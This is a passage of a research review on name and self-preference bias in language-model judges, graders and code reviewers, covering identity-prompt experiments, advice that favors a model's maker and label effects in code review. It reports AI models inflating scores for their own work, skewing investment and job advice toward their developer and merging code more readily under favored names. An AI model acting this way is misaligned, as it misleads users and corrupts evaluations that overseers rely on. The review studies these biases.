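The judge term accounts for how strict each judge is, the selector term for how good each model's selections generally are, and the selection term for how good one particular selection is. β then measures self-preference. With all ten judges, β was 0.18 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections and put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores. Without them, β was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

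Because the result depends on leaving out two judges, the researchers also ran the analysis with all ten and let self-preference vary by judge. The average was again 0.18, but its interval included zero (−0.08 to 0.44). Self-preference varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The ten models therefore show no clear shared tendency to favor their own selections, though an individual judge might still have one. Judges also have little to recognize their own work by in a list of ready-made sentences. They have more in prose, where two of Popov's three judges scored their own family's texts above the predicted level even when no filename named a developer.

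In the second experiment, the researchers added labels. For each judge they found 40 pairs, each with one selection by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored every selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", again with three repetitions. Crossing the true source with the stated one gives four average scores:

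| True source | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the true source changed it by at most 0.02. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. No developer's name appeared, so developer reputation can't explain the shift.

It is less clear how much of the shift comes from judges favoring themselves, because only one of the two labels contains the words "language model", and judges in other experiments penalized work with an AI label. Averaged over the ten judges, "your own selection" raised scores by 0.15 points compared with no label, and "another language model" lowered them by 0.28. Nearly two thirds of the gap thus comes from the second label, and some of that may be the general penalty on AI-made work. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores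 under the "own" label and hardly changed them under the other, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores. Adding a condition with the label "a person's selection" would help to measure the AI penalty.

The "own" label also identified the elements as ones the judge had earlier chosen as the most useful for a story. A judge that treats its earlier choices as reliable has a reason to score these elements higher, so the effect could reflect a belief about quality as well as a preference for its own work.

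The researchers repeated the labeled test with 90 research proposals by the same ten models, after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them in a uniform style. On ten-point scales, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, and lowered feasibility by 0.12. These effects are smaller than those for the story elements. A general bias toward its own work should have raised the judge's feasibility scores too, so the label seems to change the judge's expectations as well as its generosity.

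### Giving a model a false identity

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, borrowed a method from research on unconscious attitudes in people. The prompt lists eight pleasant words, such as "love" and "success", and eight unpleasant ones, such as "war" and "failure", in mixed order. The model writes one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each word. A choice favours the model if it pairs the model's own name with a pleasant word or its rival's name with an unpleasant one. A model with no preference would favour itself in 50% of its choices on average.

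In the companies' public chat services, all three tested models strongly favored themselves. GPT-4o chose itself 98% of the time against Gemini and 90% against Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 chose itself 97% of the time against GPT and 93% against Gemini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose itself 93% of the time against GPT and 87% against Claude. Reputation could have contributed to any of these results. GPT-4o's output attributed one set of its answers to "general perceived brand persona".

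Lehr and colleagues then ran the test on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which programmers use to reach a model from their own software, and the preference disappeared. GPT-4o favored itself in 51% of its choices against Claude and 53% against Gemini, neither significantly different from 50%. The likely reason is the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before the user's first message. In the chat service, it seems to begin by identifying the model as ChatGPT, and the API adds no such sentence.

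Adding the sentence restored the preference. When the sentence gave the model a rival's identity instead, the preference usually moved to the rival. The table shows how often each model favored its true name.

| Model | Names | Prompt gives true identity | Prompt gives rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT or Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT or Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | GPT or Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
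| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini or GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini or Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini or Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |

Lehr and colleagues invented a model called Kingo and a company, Ramp AI, that had supposedly trained it. Since no training text praises Kingo, a reputation prior can't explain why a model prefers Kingo after being told in a prompt that it is Kingo. When GPT-4o was told this, it also favoured the invented company, giving every pleasant word to Ramp AI and every unpleasant one to OpenAI.

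These percentages may overstate the preference. Without an identity, GPT-4o's choices were balanced on average but varied between responses almost as much as the scale allows. It must have given nearly all the pleasant words to one name in most responses, with the favoured name changing from response to response. If a model's first few choices determine the rest, a slight preference can determine all sixteen choices.

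A model might also favor a name simply because it appears in the prompt. Lehr and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "You are not ChatGPT", in three wordings. Under two of them, GPT-4o favored GPT over Gemini in 42% and 44% of its choices when told it wasn't ChatGPT, and in 77% and 82% when told it wasn't Gemini. A simple effect of seeing the name would produce the opposite pattern. Under the third wording the order was reversed, at 50% and 38%. The identity stated in the prompt seems to matter more than the mention of a name, but the wording can reverse the smaller effects.

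### Companies, chief executives and decisions

The models also favored the company that matched the identity in the prompt. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google in 98% of its choices when prompted as ChatGPT and in 10% when prompted as Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash favored Google over Anthropic in 74% of its choices when prompted as Gemini and in 13% when prompted as Claude.

Identity had less influence on which of the companies' chief executives the models favored. GPT-4o favored Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman in 62% of its choices as ChatGPT and 91% as Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash favored Pichai over Altman in about 95% of its choices under either identity. GPT-4o also favored Altman over Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in 80% of its choices as ChatGPT and 67% as Claude.

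Lehr and colleagues suggest that fame sets a baseline, which identity then shifts. Fame could explain Amodei's low position, since he was the least known of the three. It explains Pichai's lead over Altman less well, because Altman is at least as prominent in AI news. More favorable coverage of Pichai would explain that lead better. GPT-4o declined the task in 10 to 35% of attempts, depending on the condition, so its figures leave out many attempts.

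Word associations might not influence practical judgments, so Lehr and colleagues also asked the models for advice on three decisions. In one, a job candidate admired one AI model and called another overrated. In the others, a software firm was considering a security tool and a hospital a chatbot for patients, each running on one model instead of its rival. The models answered on seven-point scales, and each condition had 240 responses.

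When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it gave the hospital chatbot an average safety rating of 4.77 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 and 5.12. The option linked to the assigned identity scored significantly higher in 20 of 24 such comparisons across both models and all three decisions. Most of the differences were below a quarter of a point, but the models' ratings varied so little that a random rating of the option linked to the assigned identity is higher than a random rating of the other option about 66% of the time.

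However, the descriptions did more than name a model. The sales pitch for the security tool called one model vastly superior to the other, so the low ratings from a model with the rival's identity may have been a response to criticism of itself. A pitch that named the model without comparing it to anything would be closer to the labels that LLM judges usually receive.

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. Lehr and colleagues chose them partly because newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, were better at identifying which company had made them. In January 2026 they repeated the word test on Llama 3.3, Qwen3, DeepSeek v3.2 and Mistral Large 3, and the assigned identity shifted the preferences of all four. None of those models reasoned before answering either, so the experiments with false identities provide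 little evidence about the judges people use in late 2026.

### The role-play objection

A model could treat a prompt that begins "You are Kingo" as a request to play a role. Assistants that represent a product usually speak well of it, and the model could imitate that behavior without having any lasting preference for itself.

Lehr and colleagues reply that the preferences hardly weakened when the prompt also told the models to be neutral. They also ran the word test with the model's name replaced by "me" and "myself" and the rival's name replaced by "them" and similar words. Both models linked themselves with the pleasant words even when the prompt gave them no identity, and so no role to play. In their view, models have a basic association between "self" and "good", which attaches to whatever identity the prompt supplies.

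Neither reply settles the matter. A model that has to divide eight unpleasant words between two names has little room to follow an instruction to be neutral, and it can still role-play as Kingo under that instruction. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people associate themselves with pleasant words, so a model could learn to pair "me" with "good" from human text without applying the word "me" to itself. The results for Kingo are also what role-play would produce.

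The experiments show that one sentence about identity can reverse a model's preferences between AI companies. Researchers testing for reputation therefore need to report the system prompt. GPT-4o could appear to rate OpenAI highly in the chat service but neutrally through the API, even if what it had learned about the company was the same in both.

### Advice that involves the model's maker

A model can also favour its own company when it isn't grading anything. *Value Leakage*, from July 2026, includes three tests in which a user mentions an AI company while asking about something else.

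In the AI Bubble test, the user is considering an investment in a named company and asks how likely it is that the AI bubble will pop within five years. In AGI Tweet, the user shares a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, that tags a company, and asks how likely it is that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) at any company. Each test used six companies and three wordings, and each model gave 1,000 answers per combination. The table shows how many percentage points the estimate moved when the prompt named the model's own maker instead of one of the other five companies. A decrease favors the maker in AI Bubble, while an increase favors it in AGI Tweet.

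| Model | AI Bubble | AGI Tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.9 |

The Claude models leaned towards Anthropic, the GPT models leaned neither way, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 favoured Anthropic under all three wordings of both questions. Gemini's result in AGI Tweet comes mostly from one casual wording, under which its estimate fell by 9.7 points.

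The third test, Job Offer, is closer to judging a body of work. A user has an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another. The user asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, each with a two-sentence summary. A judge model scored every summary from 0 (a clear argument for staying) to 100 (a clear argument for leaving). The Claude models' summaries scored higher when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini again showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

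Claude Fable 5, for example, often cited a paper arguing that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one, which makes a dull offer look better. Fable cited it in 50% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. It also described the paper differently, with average scores of 60 and 53. In some summaries it pointed out that a team leader has more freedom to reshape a job, and in others it warned that reshaping has limits. A user who received only one answer couldn't have noticed either difference.

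*Value Leakage* warns against using these results to rank models. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude first, which makes a bias in Claude more likely to show up. A model that shows no bias may simply have no preference for its maker, and it might be no better at keeping other preferences out of its answers. GPT models aren't always neutral either, since a GPT agent in the same paper favored answers with GPT's name in some of its grading. The effects are also small, and a user who is told 33% instead of 36% will probably make the same investment.

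The paper bases its explanation of the difference between developers on the principles they publish. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which discusses Anthropic's mission at length and describes Claude as "central to Anthropic's commercial success". OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts more weight on following instructions and rules out treating OpenAI's revenue as a goal in itself. Claude might therefore have absorbed a concern for Anthropic that affects its answers. Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended this, because the constitution also says that Claude should not put Anthropic's interests first when it helps users. The explanation is plausible for Claude and GPT, but nobody has tested it by training a model on a different document, and it doesn't account for Gemini.

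Gemini's lean in AI Bubble looks more like a belief about Google than favouritism towards it. In summaries of its reasoning, Gemini sometimes considered Google's specific position, including the risk that AI would reduce its income from search advertising. Such answers can account for most of the lean. Claude more often mentioned having a conflict of interest, without saying whether this affected its estimate.

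Claude's lean could also come from a learned belief that Anthropic is unusually likely to succeed or is a good employer. One could check this by comparing Claude's shift for Anthropic with GPT's and Gemini's shifts for the same company. The paper's main comparison is instead between each model's maker and the other five companies combined, so it can't distinguish loyalty from a good opinion that other models share.

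### Models that mistake their own identity

A judge can favour its own name only if it can identify that name. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o 20 times, through the API and without a system prompt, which version of Claude it was. It routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0 and denied being Claude only once. Gemini 2.0 Flash typically answered that it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it. The question was leading, but neither model was as easily misled into identifying as the other. In the chat service, GPT-4o always corrected the false premise. Through the API, four reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, named the right family in 314 of 320 answers.

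Most current models rarely misidentify themselves, but it still happens. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has introduced itself as Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has called itself ChatGPT or DeepSeek when questioned in Chinese.

Using judges from companies that none of the labels name works well for isolating reputation, but less so when judges misidentify themselves. If a Kimi judge identifies itself as Claude and favors Claude's name, its self-preference will look like an effect of Claude's reputation. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking each judge which model it is, under the same system prompt used for judging.

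Mistaken identity is unlikely to explain why all three judges in Saraf and colleagues' study preferred Claude's name. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reliably identified its own model family in the tests by Lehr and colleagues. Another was ChatGPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted the suggestion that it was Claude but still showed no preference for Claude over GPT in the word test.

Lehr and colleagues also consider the reverse explanation, that the models already liked Claude and so more readily accepted that they were Claude. A reputation prior would then be influencing a model's idea of its own identity. GPT-4o's even split between GPT and Claude also counts against this explanation, as does the result for Kingo, which gained at least as much as Claude when a prompt assigned its name to the model.

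A model may correctly identify its family but not its version, because its training text ended before its release. It might recognize "Claude" as its own name but treat "Claude Sonnet 5.5" as a different model, or mistake an older Claude model for itself. A product built on the model may also give the assistant a new name in the system prompt. The Kingo results suggest that the assistant could then favor the product's name over the developer's.

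### What a reputation prior could explain

Reputation can't explain the preference for Kingo or the effect of "your own selection", because neither involves a name that a model could have read about. It also can't explain why the same model favors GPT after one sentence and Gemini after another, because what the model learned about the two companies is the same in both cases.

It could explain preferences that remain when the effect of identity cancels out. A rough way to find them is to average each model's choices over the two identities that Lehr and colleagues gave it:

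| Comparison | Model tested | Average share for the first name |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen or Llama | Llama 3.3 | 65% |
| Qwen or Llama | Qwen3 | 65% |
| Gemini or GPT | GPT-4o | 53% |
| Gemini or GPT | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% |
| DeepSeek or Mistral | DeepSeek v3.2 | 78% |
| DeepSeek or Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 35% |

A shared reputation should put both models in a pair on the same side of 50%. Qwen and Llama fit this best, because Llama also leaned towards its rival's name. DeepSeek and Mistral each kept a preference for their own name, which looks more like own-company bias, or like a false identity that didn't fully replace the true one. Gemini 2.0 Flash may be similar, since it usually said Google had trained it when asked which model it was. The averages are imprecise, because many of the original figures are close to 0 or 100% and the test can turn a slight lean into a nearly unanimous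 answer.

The hospital chatbot ratings may show another effect of reputation. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the chatbot as safer when it ran on Claude than when it ran on Gemini, whether the prompt told the rating model that it was Claude (4.09 against 3.72) or Gemini (4.10 against 3.96). Anthropic's reputation for caution could explain this, but GPT-4o showed no similar preference for Claude over GPT when its ratings were averaged across its two assigned identities. The preference for Pichai over Altman is stronger evidence because both models showed it under both identities, but it concerns people rather than the quality of a developer's work.

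Reputation also explains the votes in Saraf and colleagues' study better than self-preference does, because all three judges ranked the names in the same order. But ChatGPT-4o favored Claude's name on blog posts, whereas GPT-4o without an identity divided pleasant words evenly between Claude and GPT. Claude might have had a reputation for good writing in particular, which a list of words like "peace" and "agony" wouldn't reveal.

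An experiment could separate reputation from self-preference by giving every judge an invented identity, such as Kingo, and asking it to score the same texts under real developers' names. None of the labels would match the identity in the prompt, so a preference shared by all the judges would be hard to attribute to self-preference. Training might still bias a judge toward its true maker, but that bias would favor a different company for each judge.

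## Experiments on agents that review or grade work by named models

Coding agents now review one another's work, often with the author's name in view. On GitHub, an agent proposes a change to a program by opening a *pull request*, which another agent may comment on before the change is accepted. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests that coding agents opened between January 2024 and April 2026. AI products reviewed at least 248,641 of them, and in 45,269 cases a reviewer was a different product from the author. These cross-product cases rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. They recognized many of the authoring agents by signatures in the pull request, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author, which a reviewing agent may also read.

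CodeRabbit, a product that only reviews code, suggested restructuring more often for code written by Claude Code (35.0%) than for code written by GitHub's Copilot (10.5%). But the two agents wrote different code, which may have needed different comments, so these records can't show whether the author's name affected the reviews. Testing that requires an experiment in which only the name changes.

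### The same code under different authors' names

A code-review experiment from September 2026 used this design. The experimenter had noticed that Claude Opus 5, when directing OpenAI's Codex agents, sometimes assumed that code they had not yet written would contain a bug.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two versions of 100 pieces of Python code, one clean and one with a single deliberate bug. Each piece is 26 to 45 lines long. In one pair, the buggy version sorts numbers as if they were text, which puts 10 before 9. Every clean version passed its tests, and every buggy version failed at least one. The results use only 63 of the pairs, ten that the experimenter checked by hand and 53 that a Claude agent screened.

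The reviewers were Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All three are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Each read the code with a "submitted_by" line naming its author, then had to answer MERGE or TEST. Testing would take 3 minutes, and merging a bug would cost 2 hours. The experimenter compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two words:

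P(MERGE) = p(MERGE) / (p(MERGE) + p(TEST))

The results are averages of this figure over the clean and buggy versions. The figure comes directly from the model's probabilities, so it has no random variation from sampling answers.

If the chance of a bug is b, merging loses 120b minutes on average and testing loses 3. Merging therefore loses less time only when b is below 3/120, or 2.5%. Half of the snippets contained a bug, so a reviewer that couldn't tell good code from bad should have tested every snippet.

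An author's record could reasonably affect this decision. The reviewer should merge only when the chance of a bug is at most 2.5%, or odds of 1 to 39. If half of an author's snippets have bugs, the evidence in the code must be at least 39 times as likely for clean code as for buggy code. If one snippet in five has a bug, a factor of about 10 is enough. In this experiment, however, the names carried no information about bugs, because every name appeared on the same 63 pairs.

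The labels included models from 11 developers, three invented model names and the generic "an external assistant". The experimenter also asked each reviewer whether it recognized a model's name and who had developed that model. When asked afterwards who had submitted the code, the reviewers answered correctly 99.8% of the time, so they had not simply overlooked the label.

### Results for the three reviewers

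The table shows each developer name's group in each reviewer's ranking, where group 1 was the most favorable to merging. Qwen's ranking has seven groups, Gemma's six and gpt-oss's three.

| Name in the tag | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mistral | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Zhipu | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 3 | 1 |
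| Google | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Placebo labels | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 01.AI | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Moonshot | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 2 | 1 |

gpt-oss became more cautious whenever the tag named anyone. "An external assistant" lowered its merge probability the most, by 0.20, so much of this caution has nothing to do with reputation. OpenAI's names lowered it the least. The names of Google's Gemma models changed 34 of its 126 decisions from MERGE to TEST. Since half of the snippets had bugs and testing was cheap, this extra caution would actually have saved time.

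The leniency towards OpenAI looks more like own-company bias than reputation, because neither of the other reviewers ranked OpenAI's names above the middle. Qwen ranked its own maker, Alibaba, last, but that isn't a shared reputation either, since both other reviewers ranked Alibaba near the top. Gemma ranked its own maker, Google, in the middle.

Qwen strongly favored Anthropic when the prompt was in English. Even the least favored Claude name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better than every Qwen name and all three invented ones. Compared with no label, placebo labels raised Qwen's merge probability by 0.077, and the names of models it recognized raised it by 0.100. Recognition added only about 0.023 on average, so most of the effect came from having any label at all. The label "Claude Opus 4.6" added 0.189.

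Without a label, a bug lowered Qwen's merge probability by only 0.07, from 0.16 to 0.09. The name of one Claude model raised it by more than twice that amount. If Qwen merged code at the rates these probabilities imply, and the name raised them equally for clean and buggy code, the average time per snippet would rise from about 8 minutes without a label to about 19 with that Claude model's name. Testing every snippet would take 3 minutes each.

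Qwen's training text can't include reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, because none of the reviewers' training text is recent enough to cover models from 2025 or 2026. The bonus must come from something older, most likely the reputation of earlier Claude models. This is the clearest sign so far that a judge can extend the reputation of a family's older models to a new one that its training text doesn't cover.

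### The language of the prompt

The experimenter translated the instructions into Polish and Chinese but left the code, the tag and the two possible answers unchanged. The table gives Qwen's merge probabilities without a label, then the changes and differences that labels caused.

| | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label, clean code | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| No label, buggy code | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
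| Placebo label | +0.077 | −0.021 | −0.031 |
| Recognized name | +0.100 | −0.010 | +0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.189 | +0.031 | +0.080 |
| Own family minus other families | −0.056 | +0.005 | −0.011 |
| US names minus Chinese names | +0.027 | −0.012 | −0.039 |

A placebo label made Qwen more willing to merge in English and less willing in the other two languages. Someone who tested only one language and compared names only with no label could therefore conclude that naming an author helps or hurts, depending on the language.

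The advantage of Claude's name is more stable. The name Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.112 in English, 0.052 in Polish and 0.111 in Chinese when compared with placebo labels instead of no label. Recognized names also did slightly better than placebos in all three languages. The change of sign therefore comes mainly from Qwen's reaction to having any label, and comparing against placebos removes most of it. Qwen's harshness towards its own family is less robust, since it is small in Chinese and absent in Polish.

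In one version of the experiment, testing code cost the same as merging a bug. Merging could then never cost more than testing, however unreliable the code's author, so the name shouldn't have mattered. Yet the effect of a placebo label differed by 0.181 between English and Polish, so its size was at least 0.09 in one of the two languages. Qwen evidently wasn't using the labels to work out which choice cost less.

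None of the reviewers consistently favored its own country. With English prompts, Qwen, a Chinese model, slightly favored American names, Gemma slightly favored Chinese ones, and gpt-oss showed no clear preference. Qwen favored Chinese names when the prompt was in Chinese and, less strongly, when it was in Polish, which suggests that the Chinese prompts weren't simply bringing out national loyalty. When the experimenter put the author's name in a sentence instead of on a separate line, the difference between Chinese and Polish prompts reversed.

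The experiments found no general preference between open-weight models and closed ones, which only their developers can run. gpt-oss favored closed models by 0.040, but its preference for OpenAI could explain this, since it recognized only one open-weight name and four closed ones, two of them GPT models.

### Whether the reviewers' rankings agree

If the reviewers had learned the same ranking of AI developers from similar web text, the names that helped with one reviewer should also have helped with the others. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of reviewers, over the labels they shared. An asterisk marks a correlation whose 95% interval excludes zero. The cost ratio is 40 to 1 unless stated otherwise.

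| Pair of reviewers | Shared labels | English | English, equal costs | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Gemma | 15 | +0.15 | +0.22 | −0.26* | +0.15 |
| Qwen and gpt-oss | 7 | −0.25 | −0.68* | −0.71* | −0.43 |
| Gemma and gpt-oss | 7 | −0.14 | +0.25 | +0.61 | −0.18 |

Only three of the twelve correlations are clearly different from zero, and all three are negative.

Each reviewer seems to have its own stable ranking of the labels, and measurement noise can't easily explain the lack of agreement between reviewers. When the experimenter split the snippets in half and ranked the labels separately on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96 for Qwen, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.68 for gpt-oss. If the reviewers shared one ranking, results this repeatable should have produced correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between reviewers.

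This is evidence against a single strong ranking that all models have absorbed, but the small number of shared names weakens it considerably. Two random orderings of seven names have a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7 about one time in eleven. The intervals don't account for this, because the experimenter calculated them by resampling the snippets and not the names. They indicate how the result might change with other code, but another set of named models could produce quite different correlations. With so few names, the negative values also don't show that Qwen and gpt-oss hold opposite opinions of AI developers in general.

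A rough check that uses more names, based on the order of developers in the earlier table, also shows little sign of agreement. With each pair's own makers left out and grouped developers treated as tied, the correlation is about 0.45 between Qwen and Gemma and about 0.2 between each of them and gpt-oss. The 0.45 comes from both models ranking Moonshot and 01.AI low, and it falls to about zero without those two developers.

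The reviewers' knowledge cutoffs also differ. Opinions of AI companies change quickly, so models trained on web text from different times could rank the companies differently even if each accurately reflected the opinions in its data. This might explain a few swaps between companies ranked next to each other. It is a less convincing explanation for Mistral, which ranked first when Gemma was the reviewer and in the last group when gpt-oss was.

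The reviewers had to answer without reasoning first, which may matter more. A model that can't work through the code judges it less reliably, so reputation should have more influence. Reasoning might shrink the label effects or change their order, though *Who Endorsed It?* found that reasoning models were about as susceptible to endorsements as other models. The experiment also included no closed models, which many companies use to review code.

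### One model's answers under four names

The Agentic Grading test in *Value Leakage*, by Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, used closed reasoning models as agents with tools. The graders were Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max in Qwen Agent. Each grader opened a file of ten questions with four answers apiece, chose the best answer to every question and wrote its choices to a new file.

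Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the answers, but a column in the file credited them to Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers assigned these names at random for every question, so a grader that ignored them would have chosen each name 25% of the time. The questions were everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset or proofs in real analysis from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems. Each grader judged 250 files from each dataset, or 2,500 questions.

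All three graders preferred answers credited to the two larger models. When Claude Code graded the proofs, it chose the one credited to Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time, the one credited to GPT-4o 26% of the time, and one credited to either of the two smaller models the remaining 37%. A grader that finds four similar proofs hard to tell apart may, as a shortcut, pick the one credited to the model it expects to be best.

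The preference for the grader's own company was weaker. Claude Code preferred Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-4o mini on both datasets. Codex preferred GPT-4o to Claude 3 Opus on the everyday requests and GPT-4o mini to Claude 3.5 Haiku on the proofs, but showed no preference in the other two comparisons.

Each grader might believe that its own company's models are better. To check, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well each named model would do on each kind of task. They asked each question 100 times with reasoning turned off, and asked about one model at a time so that the comparison wasn't obvious.

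On the everyday requests, the models' ratings contradicted their choices. Claude rated GPT-4o above Claude 3 Opus but chose Claude 3 Opus more often, while GPT-5.4 rated Claude 3 Opus slightly higher but chose GPT-4o more often. On the proofs, Claude's ratings matched its choices, so its preference there could reflect a belief about ability.

The mismatch suggests own-company bias, but a model's stated opinion of a source can be a poor guide to its choices, as Khan and colleagues found with shops. The ratings also came from models answering without reasoning, whereas the graders used reasoning. *Value Leakage* also argues that it would be a surprising coincidence if both graders thought more highly of their own company's models, but two graders that each leaned one way at random would both lean towards their own company one time in four.

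Qwen Agent's results are more informative because none of the answers were credited to its maker's models. It favored answers credited to Anthropic's models on both datasets. Claude Code's preference for Anthropic's models could therefore come partly from their reputation. Reputation explains Codex's results less well, because Codex had the opposite preference from Qwen Agent on the everyday requests.

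A judge model read everything the graders wrote for the user in 1,500 runs and found no case in which a grader mentioned possible label bias or gave a label as a reason for its choice. Some reports listed the four model names, but only to describe what was in the file. This test did not cover the graders' private reasoning or tool calls, so the graders may have discussed the names there.

### Related tests with code

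No one appears to have repeated either experiment exactly. *The Quiet Bundling* comes closest, and it reports no meaningful own-company bias. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex each graded 25 pieces of Python code at five levels of quality. The prompt credited the code at random to Claude, Codex or a human programmer, or named no author. Claude graded code credited to Claude and to Codex about equally. Codex gave slightly higher grades to code credited to Codex than to code credited to Claude, and both agents gave somewhat higher grades to code credited to a person.

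This result is compatible with Agentic Grading. The agents in *The Quiet Bundling* graded code whose quality varied widely, while those in Agentic Grading had to pick a winner from similar answers, where a slight preference for a name can decide the outcome. The labels also differed, since "Claude" and "Codex" don't indicate the model's size. However, the article gives no figures for these grades, so a bias of the size Popov measured could have gone unnoticed.

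Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how naming a model affects a judge's choice between two code samples, one correct and one incorrect. They added a note attributing the first sample to "the well-known model 'AlphaCode2'", a Google DeepMind system for programming contests, and the second to an anonymized system. The table shows how the note changed the accuracy (in percent) of a small judge, Qwen3-4B.

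| Task | AlphaCode2's sample is correct | Anonymous sample is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 67.5 → 70.0 | 75.4 → 75.7 |
| Repairing code | 74.4 → 77.8 | 79.8 → 78.7 |
| Writing tests | 58.4 → 43.5 | 71.1 → 72.6 |

If a judge favors the sample attributed to a well-known model, its accuracy should rise when that sample is correct and fall when it isn't. Only the repair task shows that pattern, and the changes are small. On the test-writing task, the judge's choices shifted sharply against the sample attributed to AlphaCode2. Distrust of AlphaCode2 probably doesn't explain the shift, because several unrelated notes had the same effect. For example, a note that 90% of developers preferred the first sample's style lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 43.8%.

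These figures are also less reliable than the sample of 5,352 pairs would suggest. A general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time, so results with and without a note may cover different pairs. When the note said the first sample came from the judge's own model family, accuracy changed by at most 3 points, with no consistent preference for that sample.

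### Evidence for and against a shared ranking

Models agree quite well about news outlets and journals, so it would not be surprising if they also ranked AI developers similarly. So far, judges from different companies have agreed most clearly about model size. All three graders in Agentic Grading preferred the names of the larger models, but they might not have needed to know the models' reputations, since "mini" in a name already suggests a weaker model.

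The best evidence for a ranking of developers is still the 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues, in which three judges all put Claude's name first and Gemini's last. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* points out that self-preference may have played a part, since each judge's own name was among the three. Two Qwen judges also favored Anthropic's names, which self-preference would not explain. But they belong to one model family and may have learned this preference from the same training data, so their results are closer to one additional piece of evidence than to two.

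Gemma and gpt-oss did not put Anthropic first, and gpt-oss's order conflicts with Qwen's in several other places. Popov's scores also fit poorly with a shared ranking. Suppose all judges gave the names of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same bonuses x, y and z. Each judge's score under its own maker's name, minus its average under the two rivals' names, would then be:

- x − (y + z)/2 for the OpenAI judge
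- y − (x + z)/2 for the Anthropic judge
- z − (x + y)/2 for the Google judge

If all the judges shared one ranking of the developers, the differences between each judge's score for its own maker's name and its average score for the rivals' names would add up to zero. If some judges scored their own maker's name above the rivals', at least one other would have to score its own below. In Popov's second study, where judges scored texts by their own families, the differences were +0.02 for GPT-6.1 Sol, +0.02 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and +0.16 for Gemini 4 Argon. With the other two differences as measured, a shared ranking would require about −0.17 for Sonnet, far outside its 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.07. This calculation assumes that a name is worth about the same to every judge and on every family's texts. If that is roughly true, something besides a common reputation affected the scores, most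 likely a bias in Argon towards Google.

The differences in Popov's first study (−0.04, −0.10 and +0.05) add up to a number closer to zero, but Sonnet's differences varied too much between the four documents to support a shared order.

Judges might also share several rankings, one for each kind of work. Claude could then have a shared reputation for good prose but not for reliable code. This would reconcile the agreement over blog posts in 2025 with the disagreement over Python in 2026, but it doesn't explain why three reviewers reading the same Python code ranked its supposed authors so differently.

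## Choosing, routing to and debating with named models

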